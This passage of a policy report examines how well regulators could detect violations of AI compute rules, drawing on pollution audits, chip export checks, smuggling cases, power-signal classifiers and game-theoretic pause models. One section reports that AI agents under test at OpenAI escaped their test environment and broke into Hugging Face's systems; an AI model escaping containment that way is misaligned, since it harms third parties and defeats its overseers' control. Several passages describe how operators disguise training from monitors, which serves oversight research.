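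A small number of audit firms might also behave better, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they cite recent American history, including the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, as evidence that reputation is not enough without oversight. Random assignment would also need adjusting, because an auditor may need months to understand a large company's systems. A regulator might assign the same auditor for several years instead of choosing a new one every year.

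Rechecking one report in five would not work for AI training runs, because there are too few of them. If each visit had an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, a Gujarat auditor who made 30 visits a year to ten plants and invented the readings every time would have about a 0.1 percent chance (0.8³⁰) of avoiding a recheck all year. An auditor who falsified reports on one AI company's two training runs would have a 64 percent chance (0.8²), so a regulator would have to recheck nearly every large run. If five companies make two runs a year each, that is ten rechecks, which seems affordable. Carrying them out would be harder, because a training run that has ended leaves only its records and the finished model, whereas a factory keeps polluting and an engineer can take another sample ten days later.

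Large companies can also study a test and prepare for it. From about 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted, so the cars passed year after year. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Exposing it required a measurement that the engineers had not prepared for, because every repetition of the official test would have triggered the same software.

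Penalties may be the part of the Gujarat experiment that applies least well to AI companies. Honest audits changed behaviour in Gujarat because plants knew the board could shut them down. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits. A government might hesitate to do the same to a company that supplies AI systems to its hospitals, banks and armed forces. If the company expects that hesitation, an accurate audit will give it little reason to change.

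## What has been measured about detecting violations of compute rules

No government yet runs a compute permit system, so there are no violations to count. The closest thing to an enforcement record comes from US export controls on AI chips, which have restricted sales to China since October 2022. These controls limit who may have the chips rather than how much computing anyone may do with them, but they cover the same hardware, and violators have strong reasons to hide what they do.

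### Checks on exported goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officials to visit foreign buyers of controlled goods. These end-use checks can take place before shipment, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or afterwards, to see whether the goods are still there and in proper use. BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Grunewald gives a somewhat lower figure of 1,500 a year and thinks that few routine checks involve AI chips.

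The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that American companies made about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose 642 of them, or one in 14,600, for a check after delivery. Ninety-nine of these checks were still open in BIS's case system, and officials had not carried out 23 of them at all, which BIS managers learned only from the auditors.

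A smuggler's chance of a visit may be much higher than one in 14,600, because BIS analysts pick shipments that look suspicious. In Gujarat, inspectors who chose their own targets did far better than chance, but it is less clear that BIS's analysts do. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), on exports to Russia and Belarus, draws on interviews with the analysts. Most did not know or use the official targeting guidelines, and none had made a risk assessment. One searched the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back five years.

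The same audit gives results for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. An "unverified" result means the official could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused or had no office at the address.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

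Officials found signs of a violation in 5.6 percent of these checks, or 19.5 percent if unverified checks are included. The analysts were looking for likely violations, so neither figure can be used as the violation rate for exports in general. Nobody repeated the checks to see what the first visit had missed, so the detection rate, meaning the share of violations that the checks catch, is also unknown. The share of checks with unfavourable results rose from 1.1 to 7.2 percent in a year, which could reflect more smuggling, better targeting or stricter officials. The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

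For comparison, the US State Department runs its own checks on exported weapons. A little under a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Arms buyers may break the rules more often, or the department may choose its cases better, but the two shares aren't enough to tell which.

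BIS also has few people for this work. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the bureau has 25 enforcement officials overseas and wants 65. He also said that its enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. Grunewald counts one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, although prosecutors say that large shipments of smuggled chips have passed through Southeast Asia. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require BIS to station officers to cover every region of the world.

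Officials take a long time to punish the violations they find. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and had closed seven by the time of the audit. An investigation usually takes four to five years. Punishment that late may still deter a company that expects to be in business then, but it comes far too late to stop anyone from training a model on the chips involved.

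### Whether the fines are large enough

Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the civil penalties are too small to deter violations. The maximum is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Suppose a dealer buys chips for $1 million and resells them in China for $1.5 million, an invented markup. The dealer gains $500,000 and faces a maximum fine of $2 million. With that fine, smuggling stops being profitable on average once the chance of detection reaches 20 percent if a caught dealer also loses the gain, or 25 percent if the dealer keeps it. If the chips sell for twice what they cost, these thresholds rise to 33 and 50 percent.

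Peters is therefore right only if the chance of detection is low. Smugglers also risk prison as well as fines, with a sentence of up to 20 years possible in one pending case. BIS has recently become much stricter, reporting about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. A few large cases account for most of that money, so the increase doesn't show how many smugglers escape.

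### How many chips reach China

Estimates of smuggling differ in what they count and how. Grunewald reports that the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap if exporters in Malaysia hid the destination and importers in China had no reason to hide the imports. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules on goods in transit.

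A later estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis is much larger, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. SemiAnalysis does not publish a chip count, but the article converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Remote access means renting chips in another country. An inspector who only counts servers would not notice it, because the chips are where they should be.

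Investigators who follow paper trails find far less. C4ADS, an American non-profit, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian records alone. C4ADS counted only shipments whose documents named the chip, so its total excludes those where smugglers left the name out.

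The US Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (December 2026). In the largest, prosecutors accuse three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly sent $510 million of them on to China. A Texas case involves $160 million of chips. Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which, worth about $40 million, allegedly reached China.

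In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from the real ones. If that is true, the inspections took place but failed to detect the violation. GZERO Media adds that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections of their customers to local salespeople, who earn money from selling to those customers. Auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

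### Why seizures divided by smuggling give only a rough bound

Dividing the chips in known cases by the estimated number of smuggled chips does not give a reliable detection rate, because both numbers are uncertain. The three cases above total $710 million counting only the servers that allegedly reached China, or $2.7 billion counting all the Super Micro servers. BIS describes all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers as part of a plot to export to China. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 100,000 smuggled chips would be worth $3 billion and 1.5 million would be worth $45 billion.

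| Value of the known cases | Share of 100,000 chips | Share of 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $710 million | 24% | 1.6% |
| $2.7 billion | 90% | 6% |

The results range from 1.6 to 90 percent. Those in the left-hand column are certainly too high, because the estimate of 100,000 chips covers only 2024, while the cases cover several years. If an estimate is a minimum and covers the same period as the cases, the ratio is an upper limit on the share of smuggling that has come to light so far. More may come to light later, because investigations take years and the public hears of them only at the end.

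Even an exact ratio would not give the chance that a smuggler gets caught. One huge case accounts for most of the value, so authorities could have found a fifth of the chips but only a fiftieth of the smugglers. The ratio also doesn't reflect when authorities found the chips. Prosecutors often bring charges after the chips have arrived, and a chip that has worked in Shanghai for two years counts the same as one that customs officers stopped at the airport. Counting only seizures would fix this, but the 232 seizures the Bureau of Industry and Security reports for fiscal year 2025 cover all controlled goods. Its 65 convictions that year also include cases unrelated to chips, such as those of people who sent firearms to Mexico.

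The numerator and denominator are not independent either. SemiAnalysis supports its estimate with the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases, so a newly discovered case could raise both numbers. The ratio also combines every way of catching a smuggler, from informants to customs checks, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of end-use checks.

### How much of the world's computing power is on the map

Chips that escape export checks could still be found by locating the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public catalogue locates data centres holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although Epoch AI can trace 78 percent of the 20.2 million to an owner. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the companies.

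Neither percentage is a detection probability. The 15 percent partly reflects the scope of Epoch AI's search, which set out to catalogue only the largest sites. The 78 percent measures how well sales records identify buyers, and a known owner may still keep the chips in an unknown place. Most of these companies had no reason to hide, and many announce their data centres to investors. The figures also count chips rather than sites. If one site holds 100,000 chips and a hundred others hold 1,000 each, someone who finds only the large site has located half the chips but about 1 percent of the sites.

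A data centre's size matters more than either average. Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and those above about 10 megawatts usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such a data centre can fit on about 2,000 square metres, and a satellite analyst would not expect to see that equipment on so small a site. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with Shavit's estimate that 314 H100 chips would need a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act.

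| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What an observer sees | Data centres at least this large | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 4 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3 years |

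A site of 1,000 chips could therefore pass 10²⁵ FLOP in four months while looking much like a supermarket from above. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to enforce from space, because the same site would need about 31 years to reach it, and even a site of 10,000 chips would need three. However, Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computation a dangerous model requires, so regulators may have to lower the limit over time.

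Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to see in a power company's records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A data centre that draws 0.1 megawatts is hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 chips in one place, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that their threshold for visible sites comes from a single study using public sources. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they don't publish their success rates.

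### Recognising training from power readings

Inspectors at a declared site know where the chips are but need to find out what the chips are doing. Training and inference use the same chips, but training also repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Each adjustment, called an optimiser update, changes how much power the chip draws, and several teams have tested whether a computer can recognise the pattern.

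*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to April 2026. Classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using power, network and chip-activity readings from cooperative operators. Ansari found no published false alarm rate for detecting training from power readings, and no systematic test against operators who try to evade detection.

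In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) fitted a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples, less than 80 minutes in total, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

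A highly accurate classifier can still raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a classifier catches 97 percent of illegal training and wrongly flags 3 percent of legal work, and ten of every 1,000 samples are illegal training. For every 1,000 samples, it raises about ten correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so about three in four alarms are wrong. The proportion of false alarms rises as violations become rarer.

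The best result so far is for the narrower task of checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested this on an H200 by comparing its supply current with an earlier recording of the declared work. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, and caught all 188 episodes of training that the researchers had hidden inside declared inference. With 188 successes and no failures, the true detection rate for episodes of this kind is probably above 98 percent. But the method fails if the operator has tampered with the original recording, so inspectors would need to be sure that the chip was doing the declared work when they recorded it.

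The same test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is acceptable for one chip. At that rate, a data centre that monitors 100,000 chips separately would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since large training runs use many chips, an inspector could ignore single alarms and react only when many chips in the same job raise one together. That works if false alarms on different chips are independent, but they may not be when the chips run the same software.

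Monitoring the whole building's power supply would be simpler, but the signal contains less information. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests three ways of recognising training in modelled power data. The researchers set each one to misclassify 1 percent of ordinary inference, then tried it on seven other loads. The five that were not training all scored as training because their power use rose and fell in a similar rhythm. Two of the three methods also missed about half of one training load.

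A false alarm rate applies only to the mix of honest work on which it was measured. If 5 percent of a data centre's honest work always triggers an alarm, and the rest does so 1 percent of the time, the overall false alarm rate is about 6 percent. A regulator would have to measure the rate separately at each site, and again whenever a site takes on a new kind of customer.

Researchers have started to include deliberate disguise in their tests. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 samples of training disguised as inference, and the dataset behind *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes 59 disguised training workloads alongside 34 ordinary ones. Results against deliberate concealment are generally weaker than those for honest operators, or missing. A few academics wrote the disguises, whereas a company with billions of dollars at stake could assign a whole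 team to the problem. The accuracy figures above are best read as upper limits on accuracy against an operator who wants to cheat.

### Network taps and repeated computation

Measurements of network traffic are at an earlier stage. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated classifying workloads by the traffic between chips in a server as moderately feasible, but warned that training and inference may look too similar there because both split their work across chips. They found it less promising to classify a workload by the number of chips it uses, because an operator can divide one large job into several that look harmless.

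*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would store a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors could later check the operator's records against these hashes. The design preserves evidence, so its value depends on how well someone checks that evidence afterwards.

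The most direct check is to repeat some of the declared computation on a trusted machine and compare the results. The sampling rule for altered servers also gives the number of segments of a training record to repeat. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to build small computing clusters that both sides trust and develop tests that detect code and data designed to pass a partial repeat.

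Repeating a declared run also can't reveal a run that the operator left out of the record. To detect those, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the total declared work with an estimate from power meters. If the meters are accurate to 5 percent, a company with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 within that error, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks. Inspectors of plutonium plants have the same difficulty detecting small losses from a large flow.

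### Audits in law and in pledges

Existing legal duties mostly concern how AI companies manage safety. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and test a model itself or through independent experts. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law sets no schedule for these tests, so their frequency depends on the Commission's staff and priorities.

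California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require outside audits. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies that ignore the accord face no legal penalty.

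The European and Californian rules use compute mainly to determine which companies they cover. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on the figures companies report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A developer that understates its training compute could therefore also escape the safety duties, and an auditor who found its safety documents in order would have no reason to notice the understatement.

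Auditors would also need much better methods to catch a company that is trying to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest of its four assurance levels, which matches current best practice, as a starting point for the whole industry. The top two levels, including the one meant to withstand deception, were not yet feasible in January 2026. A compute regulator looking for hidden training runs would need something close to the top level from the start.

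### The outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended and four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The visit took at most 18 person-days, compared with the 50 a year that nuclear inspectors may spend on routine inspection of one power reactor.

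The investigation was limited to seven fixed questions, so it could not cover problems that nobody suspected when the questions were agreed. Without access to the model, the investigators could study records of what it had done but could not test what it would do under other conditions. OpenAI's right to redact affects readers most, since they can't tell whether OpenAI removed a finding or the investigators never made one.

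Suppose an audit's agreed questions cover 40 percent of the ways a company could break a rule, and the auditors detect 90 percent of the violations within that scope. If violations are spread evenly, the overall detection rate is 36 percent. Repeating the audit with the same questions could not raise the rate above 40 percent, but widening the questions to cover 80 percent would double it to 72 percent. A company that helps write the questions also knows which kinds of violation the audit does not cover.

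According to Goyal and colleagues, SB 53 did not require the break-in to be reported, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly, as those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents escaped during an evaluation.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access auditors need. In one experiment, they trained 1,500 small models and tested whether an auditor could tell a model's real answer from one that a dishonest developer had taken from a different input. The researchers planted the false answers themselves, so they knew how many there were to find. Access to the model's internal workings made the greatest difference. When the auditor only had to estimate whether a model treated two groups equally, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access. These models were tiny compared with OpenAI's, so the sizes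 of the effects won't carry over. The result still suggests that a company could hide something from auditors by denying them access to the model's internals, even if it gave them plenty of data and computing time.

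## Setting the numbers in models of compute permits and audits

A model of compute permits needs a value for every detection probability, including those nobody has measured. Modellers have chosen the unmeasured values in different ways, and these values often determine their results.

### How much detection a pause would need

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how often inspectors would need to detect violations, rather than estimating how often they would. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Either can secretly continue. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race. Otherwise, the cheater gains control of the technology.

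Each country values survival at 1 and full control at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both race. A country's payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the value of what it would then have, minus its costs.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of no catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
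| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not. With a chance p of a timely finding, cheating doesn't pay when

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This gives p ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The trailing country needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so the leader has that long to find out and respond. A 32 percent chance of detection over 12 months corresponds to a detection hazard of 0.0319 detections per month, or one every 31 months on average.

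A secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement holds in the model because a 32 percent risk of ending up in a race is just enough to make cheating unattractive. A government that regards even one successful secret advance as a disaster would want far better odds. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would require 0.192 findings a month, six times the rate that makes cheating unattractive in the model.

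Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the monthly finding rate. Monitoring with a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret advance would cost each country 5.2, more than twice what a successful pause is worth to it, so neither would accept it. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so each country will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, a secret advance still has about a 51 percent chance of success.

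The hazard of 0.0319 a month is 0.38 a year. That is above both central estimates from the seven undeclared nuclear programmes (0.12 and 0.25), but within their wide margin of error. This seemingly modest requirement may therefore exceed what inspectors and intelligence services have achieved against states that hide their work.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. In Gan's example compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later has more chips when it starts and takes less time to catch up, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

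| Months into the pause | Months to catch up | Findings needed per month | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 0.53 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.80 |

The requirement passes the cost ceiling after 18.9 months, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If compute doubled every three months, this point would come after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would move it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay in restarting a paused programme has the same effect as the faster compute growth. Gan treats compute growth as given, but an agreement that also limited new chips would make this point come later.

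Countries with similar amounts of compute have less time. In the main example, the trailing country gets 81 percent of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as it catches up. If it had the leader's compute and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan acknowledges that much of this is assumed and that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The payoff of 3.2 also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the same calibration, a trailing country that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final level of AI first, so the cheater would gain little if only finishing first mattered.

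The results also depend on the assumed risk of catastrophe. Gan's separate simulation of AI development gives an 80 percent risk for a race, compared with 40 percent in the payoff table. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The agreement would then work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

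The model also leaves out false findings. After each country pays for monitoring, cooperation at the start of the pause is worth 0.64 more than racing. If honest countries faced a 30 percent chance of a false finding that set off a race, they would lose 0.45 of that 0.64 on average. Countries would also be more tempted to cheat, because cooperation would be worth less.

### An earlier model of private regulators

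*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. A regulator that invests in good tools and staff catches an unsafe company with some fixed probability, and one that doesn't invest never catches anyone. Companies can see which kind they have hired before they decide how carefully to work.

Under their payoff formulas, a company that thinks its rival is as likely to be safe as unsafe does better by being safe once the detection rate passes 0.61. This assumes that an unsafe company works twice as fast as a safe one but has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out its prize. It also assumes that a company caught being unsafe has to slow down to half the safe speed, and that safety measures cost little compared with the prize. If the regulator stops a caught company completely, a detection rate of 0.45 is enough.

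Like Gan's 32 percent, 0.61 is the rate that deterrence requires, and the model contains no evidence that a regulator could reach it. In the model, the required detection rate also depends on enforcement, since a regulator that can only slow companies down has to catch more of them.

The model's result on how to pay regulators may be more useful to a compute regulator than the number. Bova and colleagues compare a bounty for each unsafe company caught with a payment that regulators always receive unless they miss something they should have found. Companies behave well when they face a good regulator, so under the bounty scheme that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. The second scheme still pays regulators who deter violations, but it requires someone to discover what they missed, as rechecks did for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

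### A target for declared material, applied to secret plants

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models a race between technologies that help states hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. Each side has a score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the gap is −30. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

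The paper justifies the 0.4 by citing the IAEA's target of a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. It interprets this target to mean that about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment would go undetected.

That step isn't justified, because the 90 percent figure describes a plan for sampling listed items at a declared site, and a secret enrichment plant would not be listed. The same paper acknowledges that safeguards largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

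The figure also loses its time limit on the way. Using the hazards from the seven nuclear cases, outsiders would need the following times to reach a 90 percent chance of discovering a secret programme:

| Hazard per year | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 9 |
| 0.12 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 46 |

There is a limited case for the transfer. A secret plant needs uranium, and a state that took it from a declared stock would face the IAEA's checks on that stock. The 90 percent target could then apply to that one step, if inspectors had planned those checks to meet it and their instruments recognised the defect. It would not apply to a state with its own undeclared uranium.

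The formula doesn't reproduce the target either. It gives a detection chance above 99.99 percent at the starting gap of −30, and 90 percent only at a gap of about −5. In the paper's scenario with the slowest progress in AI, the chance stays above 97 percent for the first five years and falls below 90 percent about six months later.

This affects the paper's estimates of risk, which assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. At a constant 90 percent detection rate, 0.05 attempts per decade would go undetected. If a programme took five years and the hazard of detection were 0.12 a year, 55 percent of attempts would go undetected, or 0.28 per decade.

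The rate of attempts has a similar weakness. One of the paper's arguments for a rate of 0.05 is that outsiders discovered two programmes that began between 1991 and 2024, or about 0.06 a year. This figure includes only discovered programmes, so if outsiders find only 45 percent of programmes, the true rate of attempts is about 0.13 a year.

The paper presents its index as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. In its tests, the 0.4 has little effect on the results. They depend more on the assumed minimum detection chance of 10 percent and on how many additional states would try once hiding became easier. Lowering the minimum from 25 to 5 percent raises the expected number of undetected attempts by about a quarter.

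### Values for three kinds of violation

The table below lists figures that modelers of compute audits could borrow. "Measured" means someone recorded or tested the figure in the source regime, which in most rows was unrelated to AI. Blank cells mean there is no usable evidence.

| Violation | Input | Range | Source regime | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered use at a declared site | Audit frequency | 1 to 2.3 a year | RECLAIM audits, nuclear safeguards | Measured |
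| Metered use at a declared site | Per-audit detection rate | 0.2 to 0.9 | Nuclear item sampling | Target |
| Metered use at a declared site | Hazard | 0.2 to 2.1 a year | Product of the two rows above | Assumed |
| Metered use at a declared site | False alarms | 1 to 5% per balance | Nuclear material accounting | 1% target, 5% assumed |
| Metered use at a declared site | Delay | 1 to 12 months | Nuclear timeliness goals | Target |
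| Misreported run | Audit frequency | 3 visits a year, a fifth of readings rechecked | Gujarat audit experiment | Measured |
| Misreported run | Per-audit detection rate | At most 0.12 to 0.86 | Gujarat audit experiment | Measured |
| Misreported run | Hazard | | | |
| Misreported run | False alarms | 1 per 8.8 hours on one chip | Laboratory test of chip power | Measured |
| Misreported run | Delay | 5 to 7 years | Volkswagen's emissions software | Measured, one case |
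| Undeclared site | Audit frequency | | | |
| Undeclared site | Per-audit detection rate | All above 10 MW, none below | Satellite test on known data centres | Measured, small sample |
| Undeclared site | Hazard | 0.05 to 0.46 a year | Seven nuclear programmes | Measured, discovered cases only |
| Undeclared site | False alarms | | | |
| Undeclared site | Delay | 1 to 18 years | Seven nuclear programmes | Measured, discovered cases only |

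The first five rows are for a firm that hides its excess. If the firm reports its excess openly, a model can use a probability close to 1, as in emissions trading.

For misreported runs, three visits aren't separate chances of detection, because an auditor who invents readings on one visit will probably invent them on the next. Multiplying three by the detection rate therefore doesn't give a valid hazard. Volkswagen's deception went undetected from the first cars with the software until either the independent road tests in 2013 or the company's admission in 2015, depending on which counts as detection. The case shows that a well-prepared deception can last for years, but a single case can't supply an average.

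There are no figures for how often capability research misreported as safety research would be detected. Gan's pause lets safety research continue, and verified safety research in both countries would extend the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Genuine safety research can also make models more capable. A rule that exempts safety research therefore needs a separate detection rate from the one for classifiers that recognise training.

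### Auditing a six-month run

Suppose a firm begins an illegal training run that lasts six months and fits within one calendar year. The regulator audits the site once a year on a random date, and an audit during the run has a 0.8 chance of finding it. Half of the possible dates fall within the run, so the chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. By the penalty formula, the fine has to be at least 1.5G if a firm that is caught loses its gain G, and at least 2.5G if it keeps the gain.

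Two independent audits during the run would raise the chance of detection to 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and a fine of 4 percent of the gain would be enough. A regulator that doesn't know when a run will start can instead make four audits a year, an average of two in any six months, but the chance of detection then depends on how it spaces them.

| Audit schedule | Chance of detection during the run | Smallest fine if the firm loses its gain |
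|---|---|---|
| One a year, random date | 0.40 | 1.5G |
| Four a year, all on random dates | 0.87 | 0.15G |
| One on a random date in each quarter, run starts mid-quarter | 0.93 | 0.08G |
| Two during the run | 0.96 | 0.04G |

With fully random dates, all four audits sometimes fall outside the run. One audit per quarter avoids this and still keeps the dates secret. The rows with more than one audit assume that each audit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. If the same 20 percent of violations escape every audit, no schedule can raise the detection probability above 0.8, and the fine can't safely fall below 0.25G.

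Retained logs change the calculation because an auditor can find a run after it has ended. Suppose the operator must keep logs for two years and can't alter them. With one random audit in each calendar year, two audits can be almost 24 months apart, but the auditor will still have logs for the whole gap. If reading the logs works as well as visiting during the run, the chance that the regulator eventually finds the violation doubles to 0.8, and the smallest fine falls from 1.5G to 0.25G.

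The chance of detecting the run while it is under way is still 0.4, so a model needs a separate detection probability for the response window. If old logs reveal an illegal run only half the time, the eventual chance of detection is 0.65 and the smallest fine is 0.54G.

### When the law caps the fine

Suppose compute permits had the same cap on fines as California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, and an illegal run were worth $100 million, an invented figure. Even if a firm that is caught loses the whole gain, cheating stops paying only when the chance of detection reaches

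100/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.99

Two good audits during the run detect cheating with a probability of 0.96, which falls short of this. The firm keeps $100 million 4 percent of the time and pays $1 million otherwise, so it still expects to gain about $3 million by cheating. If it can keep the model after being caught, it gains $99 million even when detection is certain.

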